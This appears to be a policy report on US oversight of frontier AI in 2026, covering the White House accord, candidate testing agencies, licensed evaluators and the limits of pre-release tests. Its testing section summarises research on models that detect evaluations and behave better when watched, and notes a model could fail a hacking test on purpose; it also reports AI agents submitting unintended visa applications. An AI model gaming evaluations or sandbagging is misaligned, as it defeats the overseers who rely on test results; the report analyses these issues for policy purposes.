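### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined President Biden's commitments in 2023, were not among the signatories. The document is one page long. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

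- **Internal controls** that track what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical dangers. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in ways the company didn't intend.
- **An internal team** that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
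- **An independent committee of the board** that receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The accord is broader in one respect than some proposals for binding law. Its controls apply during training and include unintended hacking, so they would cover the Hugging Face breach. The reporting duty proposed in OpenAI's June blueprint covered only incidents with deployed models.

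However, the auditor assesses only whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company decided to tolerate a high risk of misuse and its filters worked as designed, the auditor could report that everything was in order. The reports go to the company's board, and the four commitments don't mention giving them to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

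Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" the next day and wrote that it should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. That confidence depends on the companies keeping their word, because the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force of its own.

The accord could still have some legal effects. Arnold & Porter explained that a company that broke its public promise might face claims of deceptive practices from regulators or private parties. The SEC could act if a public company's conduct made its statements materially misleading. Such a case would be easiest to bring against a company that never hired an outside auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a company's internal controls were not "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word.

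If the signatories meet and set standards as planned, they would also face the same antitrust risk as any unsupervised standards body. Crowell & Moring noted that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Clayton in charge. Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, had already rejected a pause in AI development and argued that consumer protection law, product liability and the Justice Department could deal with the harms. Two weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was concentrating on using current law and that Clayton was mostly well received in Washington.

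The task force first met on 15 October. It set up a working group to implement the accord, led by Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It also created committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds that the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI's risks but discussed no new laws or rules. On 2 November, Arnold & Porter was still telling clients to watch for the standards that the companies would develop under the accord.

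Clayton has since moved some way towards compulsion. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he explained why the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said the government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites. The task force's charter reportedly also covers whether there should be a legal duty to report breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

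A reporting duty would not require anyone to examine a model before release. But by imposing one, the government would concede that it can't rely on companies to volunteer bad news, and the same doubt applies to test results.

Existing law also has limits here. The main federal statute on computer hacking generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access, which may be hard to show when an AI agent does something nobody planned. Product liability works better for accidents, but courts award damages only after an injury. Neither gives officials a right to inspect an unreleased model.

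The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force will recommend enforcement priorities, write guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation or bring charges. This could make enforcement more consistent, but it also gives political appointees more influence over which companies face a case.

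Democrats in Congress doubt that this will last. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that Representative Lori Trahan told CNN the effort lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation. Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections. A president can quickly adapt a voluntary scheme when the technology changes, but can also abolish it, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Clayton's group has 120 days, until February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations, and by then Democrats will control both chambers of Congress.

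## Which institution should hold the authority

If Congress makes any of this oversight compulsory, it must decide who runs it. The bills and company proposals offer five candidates: CAISI, the NSA, a new AI security office in the Commerce Department, an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, and licensed private evaluators. They can be compared on four criteria. An overseer needs staff who can examine a frontier model and income that does not depend on developers. Officials should not be able to suppress its findings or dismiss its head for unwelcome ones. It also needs legal power to demand access to a model, because otherwise it sees only what companies choose to show it.

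| Candidate | Technical competence | Independence from developers | Independence from political pressure | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Good, but the staff is small | Public money, but tests need the company's consent | Weak: the White House removed a director in April 2026 | None |
| NSA | Best on cyberattacks | Public money | Weak: a defence agency that works in secret | None today; compulsory access under the American AI Security Act |
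| New Commerce office | Unknown until someone staffs it | Public money, in a department that promotes business | Depends partly on who appoints its head | Rulemaking and licensing of evaluators under the FRONTIER Act |
| Energy Department programme | National laboratories and supercomputers | Public money, but the department works with AI companies on computing | Weak: run by a member of the Cabinet | Compulsory access and a ban on release for companies that refuse |
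| Licensed private evaluators | Uneven, in a small profession | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Better, unless officials misuse the licence | Only what a statute or contract gives them |

No candidate institution is well funded, legally powerful, and independent of both the president and the AI companies. Congress can give an agency money and legal powers, but the agency answers to the president. Private evaluators are more independent of the White House but have closer ties to the companies.

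### CAISI's staff, money and leadership

CAISI already tests frontier models, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was on that staff but had left CAISI by late July.

CAISI has little money. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer put the year's total at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimated that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the British budget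 at about eight times CAISI's. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, because Transformer's starts from $15 million and the Associated Press' from $10 million.

The difference seems to affect results. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some in confidence, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

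Three people have led the office since April. The White House removed the first, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head. The office still had no permanent head in November.

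Hiring regulators who recently worked at the companies they will examine raises a fair concern, but banning former employees would exclude much of the talent CAISI needs. Federal ethics rules already offer a milder remedy by keeping officials out of decisions about a former employer for a set period.

Accounts differ on how much work CAISI could do last summer. Dean Ball, who contributed to the AI Action Plan as a White House staffer, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos and could not even communicate with other agencies. Two sources told Transformer that testing and research had continued. The order may have covered only some of the work or ended before Transformer asked, but neither account includes dates.

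The evidence that CAISI stopped publishing is firmer. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. By August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement had also changed, and that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office there.

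Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others hope the new arrangement will bring CAISI more prominence and money. Their hope is reasonable, because CAISI played only a minor part in the June decisions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But if CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has altered a finding. A legal duty to publish at least a summary of each assessment would add little work and make interference easier to detect.

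### What Congress has offered CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give CAISI a statutory basis. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June with $20 million a year for the office. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the office needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a procedural rule barred the committee from exceeding $20 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, agreed at a July hearing that CAISI could use more resources, FedScoop reported.

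The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would help CAISI compete with private salaries by letting the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay scale and pay them as much as the vice president. The centre's director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which might give CAISI more influence than it had in June. The $20 million would be an authorisation, so appropriators would still have to provide the money each year. The law would expire after five years.

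Under the bill, CAISI's testing would stay voluntary, and its director would have no regulatory or enforcement authority. No federal, state or local government could use the information a company provided to regulate the related activity. This restriction makes sense for voluntary testing, because companies will share more if governments can't use the information against them. But if Congress later wanted CAISI's tests to support an order against a model, it would have to rewrite the restriction or set up a second testing team.

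### The NSA and the Energy Department

The NSA has the hacking expertise, classified facilities and cleared staff that CAISI lacks or has little of. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA a model before its first release and after any substantial modification, along with information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment, according to MeriTalk. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, so the agency would need help from scientists elsewhere in government.

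The NSA also has its own interest in the results. It defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both jobs. Its officials might recommend fixing a flaw or exploit it instead, and the public would have no way of knowing which they chose.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours executive discretion and secrecy. He thought it overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The NSA is also not well protected from politics. In April 2025 Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, without giving a public reason.

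Developers can also influence the NSA's work through the White House. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks campaigned overnight against the May draft of the executive order before Trump shelved it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the signed version gives AI companies significant influence over which models qualify for testing. An agency that takes no money from developers can therefore still apply rules that those developers helped to weaken.

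The Energy Department has a stronger legal mandate on offer. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes how its testing programme would work:

1. Within 90 days of the law's enactment, the department would begin standardised tests, some of them classified, of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
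2. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data, model weights and other technical details on request.
3. The department would attack each model with methods at least as strong as those it expected from real adversaries. Where feasible, it would also arrange outside assessments and blind tests.
4. The developer would receive a formal report on the model's risks.
5. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results, including possible licensing requirements, and would update it every year.

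Under the bill, a developer that refused to take part could not release the model, even as open weights, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The ban covers only developers that refuse, so a company that cooperated could apparently release a model even after an alarming report. The bill leaves the decision on a pass mark to the later plan. The department would also draw up options for government control, "including potential nationalization", in case the tests suggested superintelligence was likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

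The Energy Department is a serious candidate on competence because its national laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and have decades of experience with nuclear secrets. According to Transformer, some House members have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because Commerce's mission is to promote economic growth. But the Energy Department has a similar conflict of interest, since it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

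In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. An AI oversight programme in the Energy Department would bring regulation and promotion together again unless Congress gave the programme separate management.

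### The FRONTIER Act's new office and the choice of its head

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a new office in the Commerce Department. The July version would put an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of nearly everything except emergency orders, which the Commerce Secretary would issue. The under secretary would write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, license outside evaluators (IVOs), and receive incident reports. The main rules would be due within 180 days of enactment.

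The bill gives this large job to an office that it creates in one line of its definitions. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no section that would fund or staff the office, and it doesn't mention CAISI. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have put the existing CAISI into law, with a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary and an authorisation of $100 million, according to Trahan's office. Under the July bill, the new office would have to recruit its own experts, probably in competition with CAISI, while writing three sets of rules in six months.

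Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary alone would have chosen the under secretary. Trahan's revision, which she summarised on 19 November, gives the job to an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the details could change.

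The July arrangement was unusual because the Commerce Department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. It was probably lawful, since the Constitution allows Congress to let a department head appoint "inferior officers", broadly those who work under a Senate-confirmed superior. But it would have let one Cabinet member choose the person who licenses every evaluator, without a public hearing.

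Confirmation lets senators question a nominee under oath about investments, past employers and technical knowledge, and reject the nominee. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have a 56–44 Senate majority from January, so Trump would need some Democratic votes to confirm his nominee. A nominee with close ties to one developer would find it harder to get the post than under the July bill.

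Confirmation does much less to protect the official afterwards. The president can normally dismiss an assistant secretary at will, and Senate confirmation didn't prevent Haugh's dismissal. Replacing a confirmed official requires another nomination and hearing, which discourages a quick removal like Burns's. But the president can usually put an acting official in the job for some months. Congress might try to forbid dismissal without good cause, but in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the single head of an agency with broad regulatory powers.

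The Senate can also take months to confirm a nominee, so if the revised bill keeps the 180-day deadlines, an acting official might write the first rules. Congress could avoid this by starting the 180 days at confirmation, but developers would then be left without rules if the Senate and the president couldn't agree on a nominee.

### Regulatory markets

The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators resemble the private regulators that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Anthropic's Jack Clark described in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the money, expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. In their system, the government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it.

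Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. Unlike FINRA, which has no direct competitor, these regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, which might range from inspections to software that monitors a model. The government checks whether the regulated companies achieve the required result, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

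Like Hassabis's standards body, private regulators could pay market salaries. They could also sell their services in several countries. But competition for clients could encourage evaluator shopping. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this race to the bottom, so the government must be able to tell when a private regulator is doing a bad job.

The July bill copies several parts of the design. A licence applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a plan for keeping them up to date. The under secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but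 the developer had not acted.

That exception gives the evaluator a good reason to put bad news in writing. But the outcome is vague. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators could disagree widely about that, because they would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to set the outcome, but here the private evaluator would in practice decide much of it.

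The market would also be tiny. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain an IVO. An evaluator with one or two such clients could hardly afford to lose one. The government would also find it hard to revoke a licence, since revoking one of only three might leave a developer with nobody to examine it. Because catastrophes are rare, a careless evaluator might have a clean record for years.

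Evaluators are in an even weaker position today because developers can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press pointed out. The bill would fix part of this by giving an IVO access to unredacted material at any time. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs remained independent, although each developer would still hire its own IVO.

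### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their inspectors comes from pollution audits in India. In the state of Gujarat, certain plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state pollution board. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

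The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under the new system and left the rest to hire auditors in the usual way. They changed several things at once for the first group:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
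- **Back-checks.** Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants, without warning the auditor, and measured the same pollutants again.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to the new system having more honest auditors.

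The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones, probably because the pollution board now had accurate figures and could impose heavy penalties, including closure, on serious violators. More truthful audits might change much less under a law that let a developer publish a bad result and carry on.

The finding about incentives should also apply to AI, because an evaluator who gains nothing from a lenient report has less reason to write one, whether there are 400 clients or five. Several of the proposals do not reflect this finding. The FRONTIER Act's July text lets a developer hire its own IVO. Anthropic's October draft would also let companies pay their evaluators, although Anthropic's June framework had listed random assignment and a common fund as options.

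Random assignment would be harder with so few evaluators, some of whom would have conflicts of interest with particular developers. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, and a new draw every year would waste much of that knowledge. A draw every two or three years might be a reasonable compromise. Central payment avoids these problems, because Congress could charge developers a fee and have an agency pay the evaluators regardless of how it assigned them.

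Back-checks are the part of Gujarat's experiment that transfers least to AI, because its auditors misreported a quantity they knew how to measure, while AI evaluators often have to work out what to measure. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and expect roughly the same reading. A government team could do something similar on some cyber tests, where a model either breaks into a system or doesn't. For loss of control, two competent evaluators might design different tests and reach different conclusions, and their disagreement wouldn't show that either had cheated.

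### Boeing's inspectors and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, faulty data from a single sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them.

The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, concluded that this arrangement created conflicts of interest. The committee found that some of the employees who represented the FAA knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic, but had not told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had felt undue pressure.

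The Transportation Department's inspector general also reported in 2021 that key FAA certification engineers said they hadn't known Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, although some of the agency's flight-test staff had known. An international panel of aviation regulators had likewise found in 2019 that the FAA was not fully aware of what MCAS did. The FAA office that supervised about 1,500 Boeing representatives had only a few dozen staff.

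The comparison with AI is imperfect because Boeing's representatives were its own employees, while the FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to be independent of the industry. Boeing managers could directly affect the representatives' careers, which is a stronger pressure than an outside firm's fear of losing a client. The case is a better warning about developers that test their own models, as most do now, and about auditors that simply confirm a company's internal controls.

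An AI regulator could also fail to notice a change in a product it oversees. The FAA had detailed standards and decades of experience with airliners, yet it lost track of one system as the manufacturer revised it. AI developers revise models more often than manufacturers revise airliners, and some revisions, such as giving an agent new tools, can alter what a model can do. Six-monthly reviews like those in Anthropic's framework could miss such a change.

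After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress still let manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but under tighter rules. A law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each of these employees, protects them from interference and obliges manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems. Those reforms depend on government engineers who understand what the manufacturers tell them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an under secretary would have to judge evaluators' methods and revoke licences when those methods became obsolete. Without its own testing staff, the office would depend on outside advice to recognise obsolete methods. CAISI's engineers could do this work and also repeat a sample of the evaluators' tests, which is a reason to expand CAISI rather than build a separate office.

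## Whether pre-release review should be compulsory, and what tests can show

Even a skilled overseer is of little use if developers can refuse review, and requiring review by law helps little if the tests can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Companies' past conduct shows whether they will submit to review without a law, but whether a test should decide a release depends on how the tests work.

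### How companies kept earlier promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments to President Biden. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

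The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, got 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let CAISI's predecessor test their models. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% matches its scores for individual companies.

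A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. But the scoring was also generous, since a company earned credit for a helpful step even if it did something else that undermined it. The scores can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because a company might have tested its models anyway.

The next promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including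 all three Chinese ones, had published nothing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap to a full score without new research. The grades cover what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

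Many of the frameworks also leave the important decisions open. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which makes the commitments hard to break. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that an outside reviewer who graded such commitments directly would have wide room for interpretation, and describes turning them into specific checks first.

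These studies are better evidence against vague promises than against voluntary ones, because a statute that only required developers to "consider" outside testing would be just as hard to enforce as a vague promise.

### Outside testing of recent models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares how nine companies tested their flagship models. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, but the comparison relies mostly on the companies' own documents and survey answers, collected up to 3 June 2026.

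| Model | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and several others |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Not specified |
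| GLM 5 (Z.ai) | None, according to the company |
| V4 (DeepSeek), Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba), Mistral Large 3 | No public mention |

Only one of the five models without reported outside testing came from an American company, xAI, which has since signed an agreement with CAISI. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that this round of agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering compulsory review. The companies had probably been negotiating for longer than a day, but the prospect of a law may have encouraged them.

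The leading American companies will therefore submit to tests, but largely on terms they have agreed to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks. Both companies have the final say over what their own reports include about the results. OpenAI's outside tests ended after its staff had begun using the model widely, whereas Meta's ended before broad internal use. The institute did not find that independent experts had checked the company's own safety evaluations for any of the nine models.

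The government's newest scheme is harder to judge because outsiders can't read its commitments and so can't repeat Wang's exercise. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

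### One rule for every developer

Suppose two companies finish similar models on 1 March. One submits its model for a 30-day review, while the other launches at once and signs up customers for a month without competition. The first company may skip the review next time. If the law requires both to wait, neither gets a head start. A company can therefore sincerely want a compulsory review that it would not undergo alone.

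Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, and some now consider what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

However, a pause sets a company back far more than a test does, so these retreats probably exaggerate how reluctant companies are to accept testing. A short review may also cause no delay if it runs while the developer prepares the launch. The competitive argument becomes stronger as the review gets longer or its result has greater consequences. Voluntary testing will probably continue to work when it is quick and leaves the decision with the company. It is most likely to fail when a tester finds a serious problem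 in a model that is about to go on sale.

A common rule would affect some developers more than others. A company that releases six models a year would wait for review more often than one that releases two. The rule would also be harder to enforce against foreign developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral, for which there is the least evidence of outside testing.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

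If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, the tester knows it has that ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be incapable, or the tester may have worded the request badly, stopped too soon, or left out a tool that an attacker would have supplied.

Testers try to rule out these explanations through elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. They use versions trained not to refuse, connect them to software tools and give them more computing time for each problem. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards for this reason. Companies also allow repeated attempts, with OpenAI counting up to 12 on some hacking problems and Meta up to 30. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation for the DeepSeek, Z.ai,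 Alibaba and Mistral models.

Repeated attempts matter because a rare success can still be dangerous. If a model completes an attack in 1% of independent attempts, the chance that a tester sees no success in *n* attempts is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which is about 90% for 10 attempts, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. The tester would need roughly 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%. An attacker who made 500 attempts at a 1% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

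Even 300 failures are evidence only about the instructions and tools used in the test. Someone may later build better software around the same model, so a correct result can be out of date within months.

Tests of a model by itself also don't measure how much it helps a person. An uplift trial measures this directly by randomly giving some people the model and others only the internet, then comparing how they do on the same task. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models, although Anthropic had run two for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Frontier Model Forum also helped fund a trial in which novices did real laboratory work with help from models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. A trial like that would be hard to fit into a three-week review.

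### Models that recognise tests, and tests that are too easy

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better during the test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a task required. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model thought it was being tested and more common if it didn't. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

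*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. These were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

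This problem affects some tests much more than others. A model can hide a bad intention by behaving well during the test, but a successful break-in shows that it is able to hack. It could still fail a hacking test on purpose, which is another reason to be cautious about treating a failure as evidence that it lacks the ability.

Models can also become too capable for a set of tests to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. In February 2026 METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model. By May METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had, so a regulator could not have used them to enforce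 a 24-hour limit.

Testers can still find a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also says the best models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports had led to engineering fixes.

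On this evidence, a bad test result can justify delaying or restricting a model, particularly for cyberattacks, where success is easy to recognise. Passing the tests doesn't establish that a model is safe, and it is weakest as evidence about loss of control, because the model may behave differently if it detects the test. A pass mark would be defensible as a way to catch some dangerous models, provided nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

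### Which models a rule would cover

A compulsory rule also has to define which models need testing. Most of the bills start with training computation, which is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this formula, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's V3, released five months later, used only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and took about 3.3 × 10^24, yet it outscored Llama on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek published. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover Llama but not V3, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover neither.

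| Rule | Dangerous model it could miss | Harmless model it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (FRONTIER Act, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act) | An efficiently trained model, or a small one trained on a larger one's answers | A very large model with no dangerous skills |
| 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research (Anthropic's framework) | A strong model from a small company | A routine model from a large company |
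| $100 million in training computation, plus $500 million in revenue (AI Kill Switch Act) | A model trained after computing becomes cheaper | An expensive model that turned out badly |
| Benchmark scores (Hassabis's plan) | A model whose dangerous skill the benchmarks don't measure | A model that knows a lot but gives attackers little practical help |
| Classified cyber benchmark (Executive Order 14409) | A model that is dangerous only in biology | A model whose hacking skill mostly helps defenders |

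Financial tests exempt small companies, but they can also exempt rich ones. The July FRONTIER Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would require annual audits only for developers with over $50 million in gross revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would be exempt. The bill would let the under secretary raise the computing and financial thresholds but has no provision for lowering them, which would be needed if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

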